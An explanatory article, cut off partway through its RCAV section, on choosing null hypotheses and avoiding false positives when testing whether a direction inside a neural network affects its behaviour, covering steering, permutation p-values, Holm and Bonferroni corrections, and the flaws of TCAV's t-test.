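# Testing whether a direction inside a neural network affects its behaviour: null hypotheses and false positives

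## What is tested and what counts as a false positive

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks. They often find a direction, which is a vector in the space of the network's internal numbers that seems to represent a concept people can name, such as stripes in a photograph or sycophancy in a chatbot's answer. The network's behaviour may not depend on that direction, so researchers test it by pushing the internal numbers along the direction, or removing the direction from them, and checking whether the output changes.

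Pushing along a randomly chosen direction usually shifts the network's output a little, so a shift on its own proves very little. The test therefore depends on how large the shift is compared with some baseline. Choosing a baseline amounts to choosing a null hypothesis, which is the statement the researcher tries to reject. Here, that statement is some version of "this direction does not matter". A false positive is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is true.

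### Activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer outputs a list of d numbers, called its activations, which is a point in d-dimensional space. A language model produces one such list at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). In these models d is in the thousands, such as 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model. A direction is a vector in this space. Researchers usually scale it to length 1 so that only the way it points matters.

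One way to get a direction is to train a linear classifier. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ran photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs through an image network, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the striped-object activations, is called a concept activation vector (CAV), and their method is called Testing with CAVs (TCAV).

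A simpler recipe needs no training. Average the activations over examples that show the concept, average them over examples that do not, and subtract:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two kinds of example. When the examples come in pairs, such as a truthful and a flattering answer to the same question, this equals the average difference within pairs.

Sparse autoencoders work without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, plus an error e:

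h = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + βₖvₖ + e

Each vᵢ is a candidate feature. A person or a language model then names it by looking at the inputs for which its coefficient β is large.

The directions these methods find can differ considerably in what they do, and one that detects a concept well can be poor at steering the model's output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In the detection test, difference of means and the linear classifier each ranked a text with the concept above a text without it about 94 percent of the time, against 70 percent for sparse-autoencoder features. When Wu and colleagues pushed the model along the same directions to make it write about the concept, difference of means scored 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2, the autoencoder features 0.165 and the classifier's directions 0.098.

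Classifiers and differences of means also always produce a direction. Kim and colleagues warned that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce a concept activation vector (CAV).

### Measuring the effect

Write g for the part of the network above the chosen layer, so that g(h) is the output score of interest, for instance an image network's score for "zebra". The gentlest measurement is the directional derivative, which is the slope of the score along v:

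S = ∇g(h) · v

The gradient ∇g(h) lists how fast the score g(h) changes with each activation. The sensitivity score S is one number per input and describes only the effect of very small changes in the activations. Computing S doesn't require altering the network's activity.

Steering is a real movement. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and compares the output with and without the addition:

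h′ = h + cv

The coefficient c sets how strongly a direction is applied, and the experimenter has to choose it. Wu and colleagues found that the model followed its instructions steadily less well as c increased, whichever method had supplied the direction. Two directions are therefore comparable only when they disturb the model by similar amounts, and giving them equal length does not guarantee this. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) chose c separately for each direction so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount.

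Removal goes the other way and takes out whatever the activations already contain along the direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, writes it, for a direction of length 1, as

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The product h · v measures how far the activations extend along v, and the subtraction reduces it to zero. The effect is typically a drop in accuracy. Jiang compares such drops with those from removing random directions, because removing a random direction can also lower accuracy.

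A network with two activations illustrates all three measurements. Let the activations be h = (3, 4), the direction v = (1, 0) and the score g(h) = 2h₁ + 0.1h₂. The directional derivative along v is 2. Steering with c = 2 moves the activations to (5, 4) and raises the score by 4, while removal moves them to (0, 4) and lowers it by 6. An arbitrary direction, such as v = (0.6, 0.8), also has a nonzero directional derivative, in this case 1.28. The derivative is exactly zero only if the direction is perpendicular to the gradient.

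### What a random direction does

Two random directions are often close to each other in two dimensions, but almost never in thousands of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two isotropic random directions (each drawn uniformly from all directions in the space), the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

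The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d.

The cosine between a random isotropic direction and the gradient has a standard deviation of about .036 at d = 768 and about .016 at d = 4,096. The directional derivative equals the length of the gradient times this cosine, so at d = 4,096 the slope along an isotropic direction is typically about one sixty-fourth of the largest possible slope. Because this slope is usually small, though rarely zero, isotropic directions are a fairly easy baseline to beat.

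Real activations do not resemble isotropic noise, so comparing them with isotropic vectors can overstate how unusual an effect is. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B tend to write opposing vectors, with cosines around −0.2. Against isotropic vectors, even a cosine of −0.1 is six standard deviations from the mean. The paper also reports a comparison with vectors drawn independently from each layer's own recorded outputs, where a typical opposing pair is only about three standard deviations from the mean.

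### Three null hypotheses

Claims that a direction "matters" run together at least three different rejections.

- The zero null: the direction's average effect on the output is zero.
- The random-direction null: its effect is no larger than that of a direction drawn at random.
- The shuffled-label null: its effect is no larger than what the same fitting procedure yields when the labels are meaningless, for example after someone has shuffled them.

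The null hypothesis of zero effect is almost never true, because almost every direction has some slope, and a test with enough inputs will detect even a tiny one. Even a large effect can be unrelated to the concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions rarely steered the models when the steering coefficient was fixed, but rivalled fitted directions on six of eleven tasks when the coefficient varied with the context.

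Luo and colleagues measured how much the two nulls differ. They built a direction against sycophancy in the language model Qwen3-14B by averaging the differences within 128 pairs of examples, and steering along it moved their behaviour score by 4.23. None of 320 isotropic directions moved the score that far, and their 95th percentile was 2.35. For the shuffled-label null, they used 320 sign-randomized directions, made by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. Four of these moved the score by more than 4.23, and their 95th percentile was 4.12.

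If a different direction in the same experiment had scored 2.0, measured precisely enough to exclude zero, we could reject the zero null. We could not reject the random-direction null, because more than one in twenty isotropic directions score higher, or the shuffled-label null, because the top sign-randomized directions also score higher. The actual direction scored 4.23, which was high enough to reject the zero null and the random-direction null, but not the shuffled-label null at the strict threshold that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance.

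A result is therefore a false positive only relative to a specific null hypothesis. A researcher who rejects the zero null for the direction that scored 2.0 has made no statistical error, because that null is false. But it is an error to conclude from this that "the model's behaviour depends on its representation of sycophancy", because that claim requires rejecting at least the shuffled-label null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim among the field's standard failures.

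### p-values from simulation

A test statistic is a number computed from the data, such as the average change in output under steering, that is larger when the evidence against the null hypothesis is stronger. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most a threshold α fixed beforehand, often .05. The false positive rate is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is true, and a test is valid if this rate is at most α. Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. A test with low power often fails to reject a false null hypothesis, so its failure to reject is weak evidence that a direction has no effect.

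A parametric test, such as the t-test, takes the distribution of the statistic under the null from a formula, and the formula rests on assumptions. Simulation replaces the formula. Build B null directions for which the null hypothesis holds by construction, measure the effect of each exactly as for the real one, and count the number b whose effect is at least as large as the observed effect. Then

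p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

With 999 null directions, of which 12 do at least as well as the real one, p = 13/1,000 = .013.

The p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1) rather than b/B, for a reason Phipson and Smyth (2010) explained in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the null hypothesis is true, the real direction is one more draw from the same pool as the B others, so its effect is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1. The count b is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B, and the probability of a count of b or lower is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

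Using b/B instead rejects the null hypothesis too often. Phipson and Smyth derive its true false positive rate, which at α = .05 is 2/21, or .095, for 20 draws and .059 for 100. The excess over α shrinks as B grows, but b/B can still be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple tests. In their example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would have p = 0 even if none had any effect. With the added 1, using few draws only reduces power.

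All this depends on the real direction being one more draw from the pool when the null is true. For shuffled labels, this requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labels leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged under the null. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) explains how an unrelated variable can break this condition. In a comparison of men's and women's brains, an effect of age makes the data non-exchangeable even where sex has no effect. Similarly, if all the striped pictures come from one website and all the others from a second, the labels also track the two sites' cameras and compression. Shuffling removes those differences between the groups along with the difference in stripes, so a rejection could be due to the websites. Flipping the signs of paired differences requires that the differences be independent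 and symmetric around zero under the null.

Isotropic directions are drawn independently from a known distribution, but every shuffle reuses the same data set, so the shuffled results are not independent of the original. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, point out that Phipson and Smyth's proof did not account for this. They show that the p-value is still valid if the permitted shuffles form a group. This means that the set includes leaving everything as it is, that every shuffle can be undone by another in the set, and that doing any two in a row is equivalent to a shuffle in the set. All reorderings of the labels form a group, and so do all patterns of sign flips. "Balanced" shuffles, which fill each new group half from one old group and half from the other, do not, and tests built on them can reject true nulls too often.

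### Several tests at once

Researchers usually test more than one direction or layer, which raises the chance of a false positive. If they run ten independent tests at α = .05 and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − .95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. In 2009 neuroscientists demonstrated the problem by scanning a dead salmon's brain while showing the fish photographs of people. The standard analysis, without a correction for the number of tests, showed spots of apparent activity in its brain.

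The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, m, and caps the result at 1. In the toy case, if .013 was the smallest p-value among ten layers, the corrected value is .13, which is no longer significant. The correction keeps the probability of any false positive across the tests at or below α, whether or not the tests are independent.

Holm's step-down correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and rejects at least as many nulls. *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* describes the procedure as ranking the m p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplying the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on down to 1. Any corrected value smaller than the one before it is raised to match. The multipliers can shrink safely because only true nulls can produce false positives. If m₀ of the nulls are true, at most m −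 m₀ p-values rank ahead of the smallest p-value from a true null, so its multiplier is at least m₀, the multiplier Bonferroni would use if it corrected for the true nulls alone.

Luo and colleagues compared their direction with three families of 320 null directions: isotropic ones, sign-randomized ones, and random ones confined to the eight dimensions in which activations vary most.

| Null family | Draws at least as large | p | Holm multiplier | Corrected p |
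|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0 of 320 | .0031 | 3 | .0093 |
| Eight main dimensions | 0 of 320 | .0031 | 2 | .0093 (raised from .0062) |
| Sign-randomized | 4 of 320 | .0156 | 1 | .0156 |

At their threshold of .01 two comparisons succeed and the sign-randomized one fails. Bonferroni would have put the last value at .047.

Corrections also set a minimum number of draws. The smallest p-value that B draws can produce is 1/(B + 1), so the smallest corrected value for m tests is m/(B + 1). If that exceeds α, the test cannot reject anything, however strong the effect. Luo and colleagues had this problem in a first screen with 100 draws per family, where the smallest corrected value for three tests was 3/101, or .0297, and the threshold was .01. Three tests at that threshold need at least 299 draws each, ten layers at .05 need 199 each, and a thousand features at .05 need 19,999 each. Small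 data sets also limit shuffling. Two groups of five examples have only 252 distinct arrangements, so a one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/252, about .004, however many shuffles are run.

A t-test has no such lower limit on its p-value. It can return a p-value of one in a billion from a few dozen runs, which is a large part of its appeal, but that p-value is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the formula.

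## The t-test in TCAV and why it rejects too often

TCAV includes a significance test because any set of images produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues retrained each CAV hundreds of times and ran a t-test on the resulting scores. Each retraining used new random images but the same concept images, so meaningless concepts pass the test far more often than its significance threshold should allow.

### How TCAV scores a concept

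TCAV requires a trained image classifier, one of its layers, a class such as "zebra" and a concept such as "striped". The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of random images. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Record the activations of both sets at the chosen layer and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. This gives the CAV, v.
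3. For each photograph x of a zebra, compute the sensitivity score S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v, the slope of the network's raw "zebra" score along v.
4. Work out the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

If S(x) is positive for 800 of 1,000 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. A TCAV score near 1 means moving towards "striped" almost always raises the zebra score, a score near 0 means it almost never does, and 0.5 means there is no consistent effect. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so a slope of 0.001 adds as much to the TCAV score as a slope of 10. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the size of the slope, but they preferred the share of positive slopes because it is easy to interpret.

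They also checked the scores in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested all four on pictures without captions to see which networks relied on them. The networks recognized cabs well without captions, and the cab images had a high TCAV score, as expected. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the cucumber images.

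This is good evidence that TCAV scores carry information about real concepts. But every concept in the experiment was present in the training pictures, so we can't use it to estimate how often TCAV accepts a meaningless concept.

### The test against 0.5

To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the training many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. Each run gives one TCAV score. They then run a two-sided t-test of the null hypothesis that the mean score is 0.5:

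t = (m − 0.5) / (s/√R)

Here R is the number of runs, m is the mean of the R scores and s is their standard deviation. With 500 runs, the p-value falls below .05 when t is above about 1.96 or below about −1.96. The TCAV paper also applies a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, which lowers the threshold from .05 to .025.

The test is based on the idea that a meaningful concept should produce consistent scores from run to run. It does remove some bad results. In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" received a high score for zebras, and the test rejected that CAV as unreliable. A CAV whose scores vary widely with the choice of random images will often fail such a test.

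The trouble is that a meaningless concept can produce consistent scores too.

### What the retrainings leave fixed

Suppose the "concept" is a set of 50 photographs picked at random, with nothing in common. The simplest way to compute its direction is the difference of means:

v = c − r

Here c is the average activation of the 50 chosen photographs and r is the average for the random images in a given run. Retraining changes r but not c. As the number of random images grows, r approaches μ, the average over all photographs, so v approaches c − μ. That vector reflects only which 50 photographs happened to be picked, but it is not zero, and the network has some slope along it. Its TCAV score for zebras might therefore be 0.58 or 0.37, and will rarely be exactly 0.5.

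CAVs from trained classifiers behave in much the same way. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study how CAVs vary when the concept images stay fixed and the number of random images, N, grows. Assuming that the CAV converges to a fixed vector, and under some milder conditions, they prove that for logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) the remaining fluctuations are approximately normal and their variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They obtain similar results for the difference of means and for support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier.

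Their experiments agree with the theory. They computed 50 CAVs at each of several values of N between 10 and 300, using networks for images, text, tables of personal data, and images combined with text. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/N in every case.

In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as N grew, even though the CAV kept getting more stable. They attribute this largely to class images whose slope along the CAV is almost zero, because a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of such a slope. Averaging the score over several runs reduces its variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs, so they recommend many runs with a modest number of random images in each.

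This is sensible advice for getting a stable score, but it doesn't make the t-test less likely to give a false positive. More runs make the average more precise without moving it towards 0.5. Suppose a meaningless concept's scores average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. After 30 runs t is about 1.1, which is not significant, but after 500 runs t is about 4.5 and the p-value is below .0001.

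The rejection is technically correct, because the t-test's null hypothesis is that the average score for *these particular concept images*, over all the random images one might have drawn, is 0.5. This is a version of the zero null, and it is almost always false. But the researcher wants to know whether the network responds to stripes, which requires at least that striped photographs do something a random handful of photographs would not. If the null hypothesis is that they do not, the rejection is a false positive.

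### The unit of replication

The unit of replication is whatever must be sampled again for two measurements to count as independent. A farmer who measures one fertilized plant 500 times will know its height very precisely, but not whether the fertilizer works, because the plant might have been tall anyway. To test the fertilizer, the farmer needs more plants. For a claim about a concept, the unit of replication is the set of concept images, and TCAV's 500 retrainings all use the same set.

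A small pool of random images causes a similar problem. If a researcher draws 500 batches of 50 images from a pool of 1,000, each image appears in about 25 batches on average. The runs then share any peculiarities of the pool, so the spread between runs doesn't reflect them.

The direct remedy is to collect several separate sets of concept images, compute one score for each, and run the t-test on those scores. This requires many images, but Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50. Dividing them into five sets of ten would give noisier directions and a t-test with only five data points.

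### How often the test errs

A simple model shows how large the problem can get. Write the score in run r as

score = 0.5 + B + Wᵣ

B is the part that comes from the choice of concept images, and its standard deviation across concept sets is b. Wᵣ is the part that comes from the random images in run r, and its standard deviation is w. In this model, both are normal, independent and centred on zero.

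A mean score of 0.5 is reasonable if the "concept" images are also random. When both sets are the same size and come from the same source, either could equally well have been labelled the concept. Swapping them reverses the CAV, so a score of 0.58 becomes 0.42. Both outcomes are equally likely, so scores average 0.5 over many redraws of *both* sets.

In a TCAV analysis only the random images change. B takes one value and keeps it through all R runs. The average score therefore has variance b² + w²/R, but the spread between runs reveals only w, so the t-test works with a variance of w²/R. Dividing the true variance by the assumed one gives the approximate variance of the t statistic:

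(b² + w²/R) / (w²/R) = 1 + R·b²/w²

In a valid t-test, the variance of the t statistic would be about 1. With 500 runs and b only a tenth of w, the variance is 1 + 500 × 0.01 = 6, so the t statistic is typically about √6 ≈ 2.4 times as far from zero as it should be. Its absolute value then exceeds 1.96 about 42 percent of the time. If b is half of w, the variance is 126 and the false positive rate is about 86 percent.

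The table gives the model's false positive rates at a nominal 5 percent. They are an illustration, not measurements.

| Runs (R) | b/w = 0.1 | b/w = 0.5 | b/w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 26% | 51% |
| 30 | 8% | 49% | 72% |
| 100 | 16% | 70% | 84% |
| 500 | 42% | 86% | 93% |

Adding runs to the t-test in TCAV pushes its false positive rate towards 100 percent, whereas extra runs normally make a test more powerful without changing its false positive rate.

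How large is b/w in practice? A formula from Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, gives a rough answer for the difference of means. The covariance of the direction is the sum of two terms:

Cov(v) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

Here n₁ is the number of random images and Σ₁ is the covariance of their activations, and n₂ and Σ₂ are the same quantities for the concept images. If the concept images are also random images, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are equal, so the ratio of the two standard deviations is √(n₁/n₂) regardless of the gradient's direction. The ratio is 1 when the sets are the same size and 2 when there are four random images for every concept image. A ratio of 0.1 would require a hundred concept images for every random one.

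This ratio applies to the slope S(x), and the ratio for TCAV scores can differ because the scores count only the signs of S(x). Still, the slope ratio suggests that the right-hand column of the table is more realistic than the left. Experiments connected with RCAV, a later method for testing CAVs, measured false positive rates of 93 to 100 percent.

The Bonferroni correction barely lowers the false positive rate. With 500 runs and b/w = 0.5, a threshold of .025 reduces it from 86 to 84 percent. A correction for two hypotheses also looks small, since Kim and colleagues' chart for golf balls covers three concepts in ten layers of one network. But even correcting for all 30 comparisons would leave the rate for each at about 78 percent. Bonferroni limits the false positives that accumulate over many valid tests, but it doesn't correct a standard error that is several times too small.

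### Comparing with random CAVs

A later version of the test replaces the fixed value of 0.5 with a measured baseline. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, train 30 CAVs for each concept, using the same concept images and a different set of random images each time. They also train random CAVs, each separating one set of random images from another. They compare the average scores of the two groups with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, and call a concept meaningful if the p-value is below .01.

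The measured baseline is better than a fixed 0.5 when the scores of random CAVs do not average 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues report that this average is often very close to 0.5, so the two tests usually compare the concept with nearly the same number.

The concept images still stay fixed. The random CAVs vary in both of their image sets, so their scores spread more widely than the concept's scores do, and this makes the standard error somewhat larger. It remains too small. Under the same model as before, with the random scores treated as independent, the variance of Welch's t statistic is about

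1 + R·b²/(2w² + b²)

With 30 runs and b/w = 1, this equals 11, and the false positive rate is about 42 percent instead of the nominal 1 percent. With b/w = 0.5, the rate is about 21 percent. These rates are lower than those of the original test mainly because the threshold is stricter and there are fewer runs. With 500 runs and b/w = 1, Welch's test would have a false positive rate of about 84 percent.

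The random scores are not fully independent either, because Nicolson and colleagues build the random CAVs from pairs of random sets, and one set can appear in several pairs. The model leaves out this extra source of error.

A fair comparison would treat the random images as the test treats the concept images. The researcher would use one fixed set of random images in place of the concept images, average its score over 30 runs, and repeat this with many other sets. If the striped photographs matter, their average score should stand out among these averages. Welch's test instead compares the concept's average with the average over all the random CAVs, and most individual sets of random photographs would also differ from that overall average.

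### Scores that pile up at 0 and 1

The t-test also assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, or that there are enough of them for their average to be roughly normal. TCAV scores can be very far from normal, especially in the last layers of a network.

In many image classifiers, the raw score for "zebra" is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. The gradient ∇g at that layer is the list of weights, so both it and the slope S(x) = ∇g · v are the same for every photograph. Either all the zebra photographs have a positive slope or none do, so the TCAV score is exactly 1 or 0. If the layers above the chosen one are nearly linear, most scores will be close to 1 or 0.

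In the last layer, a meaningless concept scores 1 about half the time, even though a score of 1 looks like overwhelming evidence that a concept matters. This is relevant to actual studies because Nicolson and colleagues concentrate on layers near the end of the network. They have good reasons to do so, such as that their linear classifiers recognized concepts more accurately there.

At the last layer, we can also calculate a false positive rate without guessing b and w. If v is the difference of means, c − r, the slope in a given run is positive when ∇g · c is larger than ∇g · r. The number of runs that score 1 is therefore the number of random batches for which ∇g · r is smaller than ∇g · c. If the "concept" images and the 500 random batches are all separate random sets of the same size, ∇g · c is equally likely to have any rank among the 501 values, so the number of runs that score 1 is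 equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 500.

The t-test fails to reject the null hypothesis only if the concept set beats between 229 and 271 of the 500 batches. These are 43 of the 501 possible counts, so the test rejects a true null about 91 percent of the time. A valid test at the 5 percent level would reject only at the extremes, for instance when the concept set beats at most 11 batches or at least 489. Under the t-test, even a rank near the middle, such as 300th out of 501, is significant.

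If every run gives the same score, the standard deviation s is zero, and the t statistic can't be computed without dividing by zero. With 30 runs, a meaningless concept gives 30 identical scores with probability 2/31, or about 6 percent. Welch's test can still return a p-value in that case, because the random CAVs do vary, and that p-value would normally be far below .01. These cases alone are enough to push the false positive rate of Welch's test well above the nominal 1 percent.

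### Replacing the sign with a smooth vote

Schnoor and colleagues set out to fix the instability of TCAV's signs. They describe the TCAV score as a vote in which each class image contributes 1 if its slope is positive and 0 otherwise. If a concept has no real effect on an image, the estimated slope fluctuates around zero, and the image is equally likely to contribute 1 or 0. More data shrinks these fluctuations, but a slope of 0.0001 still contributes 1, so the variance of the vote stays at 1/4, the largest possible variance for a quantity between 0 and 1.

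In their method, α-TCAV, each image instead contributes

Φ(α·S(x))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant α sets how steep the rise is, and as it grows the method approaches ordinary TCAV. One recommended choice is α = 1/τ, where τ is the standard deviation of that image's slope over different draws of the training images. Slopes of 0.3τ and −0.3τ then contribute 0.62 and 0.38, where ordinary TCAV would count them as 1 and 0. A slope of 3τ contributes more than 0.99. If the slope's errors are normal and every true slope was equally plausible beforehand, the contribution equals the probability that the true slope is positive.

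With a smaller α, a single CAV reproduces the average that TCAV would give over several runs. For an image with a true slope of zero, this lowers the variance by at least a third compared with the average over runs. Schnoor and colleagues therefore recommend training a single CAV on all the images, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the images among many CAVs.

The experiments used photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the CAV in each setting. They measured the variance of the scores, their error relative to a reference direction, how well they worked as probabilities, and whether different methods ranked concepts in the same order. The smooth vote makes scores more repeatable, but the experiments did not measure false positives, so they do not show whether it leads researchers to accept fewer meaningless concepts.

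Part of the method would be useful for a proper test. Schnoor and colleagues treat the concept images as a random sample, so τ includes the variation that TCAV's t-test leaves out. Under their model, if an image's true slope is zero, its smooth vote with α = 1/τ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Rejecting when the vote is below .025 or above .975 would therefore give a 5 percent false positive rate for that image.

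The rule doesn't apply directly to a whole class. The class score is an average of per-image results that all depend on the same CAV, so their errors tend to be correlated. How much the average varies depends on how similar the images' gradients are, so a researcher would have to work out the score's null distribution before choosing a threshold.

A smooth vote also can't establish whether the direction represents the concept it is labelled with. In the bird data, some attributes are more common in certain species, so a direction fitted to all the photographs can partly reflect species. Schnoor and colleagues compared this direction with one that gave each species equal weight and found that the share of positive slopes could differ considerably. Nicolson and colleagues describe a related problem called entanglement, where a CAV labelled "striped" also responds to another concept, such as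 "red". They found that entanglement made the TCAV results for a skin cancer classifier impossible to interpret. Even a valid rejection would only show that the chosen images differ from random ones in a way that affects the output.

### When a t-test is defensible

A t-test is reasonable if each data point is an independent sample of whatever the claim is about. The data in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) come close to this. The paper studies QwQ-32B, a language model trained to write long chains of reasoning, as it solves puzzles about stacking blocks. In the "mystery" version, unrelated words replace the names of the actions and relations, so "pick up" might become "attack". The researchers used 15 such vocabularies, which they call namings.

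The main analysis covers 14 namings. It excludes a fifteenth, which used random strings, because the model identified the original puzzle behind them and solved it with much shorter reasoning. This reason is unrelated to how well steering worked, so the exclusion doesn't bias the comparison in an obvious way.

For each action and relation, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged the model's activations wherever the word appeared late in successful reasoning. They mixed the resulting vectors into the activations early in the reasoning on 100 other puzzles and measured the change in accuracy. They repeated the procedure with random vectors of the same length. Their charts show the average change across namings, with standard errors calculated from the differences between namings.

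Each naming can supply one number, d, for a t-test with 14 data points:

t = mean(d) / (s/√14)

Here s is the standard deviation of d across the namings. With 14 data points, t must be above 2.16 or below −2.16 for a two-sided p-value under .05. For example, if steering had an average advantage of 3 percentage points with a standard deviation of 4 points, t would be 2.8 and the p-value about .015.

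The null hypothesis depends on what we subtract. If d is the accuracy with steering minus the accuracy without it, the t-test tests the zero null, that the average change in accuracy is zero. Rejecting it would prove little in the early layers, because random vectors also improved accuracy there. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that noise helps the model overcome the misleading everyday meanings of the words.

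A more informative choice for d is the accuracy with the fitted vectors minus the accuracy with random vectors. The null hypothesis is then that, averaged over namings, fitted vectors and random vectors of the same length give equal accuracy. On average, the fitted vectors did better from about layer 20 onwards.

The namings are a sensible unit of replication because the claim is about how the model handles unfamiliar vocabularies, and its accuracy without steering ranged from 5 to 47 percent across namings. Treating all 1,400 combinations of naming and puzzle as independent would repeat TCAV's mistake, because the 100 results within a naming share its vocabulary. A t-test across namings supports conclusions about other namings of the same kind, but not about other models, since every data point comes from QwQ-32B.

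How the vectors are made matters too. Kharlapenko and colleagues fitted one group of vectors separately for each naming, so the errors in these vectors are largely independent between namings. They made a second group, which worked best, by averaging over all the namings. Every naming uses the same averaged vectors, so their errors are shared, and the vectors used on each naming were built partly from that naming. Leaving the naming under test out of the average would remove that overlap. The random vectors should also be new for each naming, because otherwise the comparison is with one particular set of random vectors.

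Two choices could still raise the false positive rate. The researchers chose the steering strength by trying several values with the fitted vectors at layer 20, which may favour those vectors over random ones at the same strength. They also steered at several layers, so testing each layer requires a multiple-testing correction such as Holm's.

With only 14 data points, the t-test relies on the differences being roughly normal. This is doubtful here, because some namings hardly responded to steering while others gained up to 10 percentage points. A researcher could check the result with a test that randomly flips the signs of the 14 differences. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about .00006. This test assumes that the differences are independent and, under the null hypothesis, symmetric around zero, but they don't have to be normal.

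## The permutation test in RCAV and its ablation study

Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV) replaces TCAV's t-test with a permutation test, which refits the direction after shuffling the concept labels. Pfau and colleagues (2021) introduced it with a new sensitivity score in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, and ran an ablation study to measure how much each change reduces false positives. On one set of controls, TCAV had a false positive rate of 100 percent and RCAV had 13 percent. But the study was small, and rejecting the null hypothesis with the permutation test proves less about the network than it may seem to.

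### A step instead of a slope

Where TCAV uses the slope of the raw class score, RCAV steers the network. It takes a step of length c along the CAV and records the change in the softmax score:

Δ(x) = pₖ(h(x) + cv) − pₖ(h(x))

Here v is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and pₖ is the softmax score for class k, the probability the network assigns to that class. Pfau and colleagues write the step size as α, which defaults to 10 in the Keiser Lab's code for *Robust Semantic Interpretability*.

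The score for a whole class is the share of its photographs for which the change is zero or positive, minus one half:

RCAV score = (share of photographs with Δ(x) ≥ 0) − 0.5

If the step lowers the softmax score for 30 of 100 photographs, the RCAV score is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Scores range from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means the concept has no consistent effect.

The slope of the class score along the CAV and the change in score after a step can have opposite signs. Suppose the score at position a along the CAV is g(a) = a − 0.2a², and a photograph sits at a = 1. The slope there is 0.6, so TCAV counts the photograph as positive. A step of 4 moves it to a = 5 and lowers the score from 0.8 to 0, so RCAV counts it as negative.

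The softmax score can also fall while the raw score rises, because the softmax score depends on the other classes' raw scores. For example, if a step in a two-class network raises the raw "zebra" score from 5 to 6 and the raw "horse" score from 4 to 7, the probability of "zebra" falls from .73 to .27.

RCAV still counts only signs, so the objection that Schnoor and colleagues raise against TCAV's votes applies to it too.

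### Shuffling the labels

The permutation test asks how often the same procedure would give an equally extreme score if the concept labels meant nothing.

1. Train a linear classifier on the true labels and compute the RCAV score of its CAV.
2. Shuffle the labels among the images, keeping the size of each group the same.
3. Train a new classifier on the shuffled labels and score its CAV with the same step size and the same class photographs.
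4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 500 label-permuted directions.
5. Calculate the share of these directions whose score is at least as far from zero as the real one. This share is the p-value.

If the real score is 0.2 and 40 of the 500 label-permuted directions score at least 0.2 or at most −0.2, the p-value is .08. Pfau and colleagues then apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

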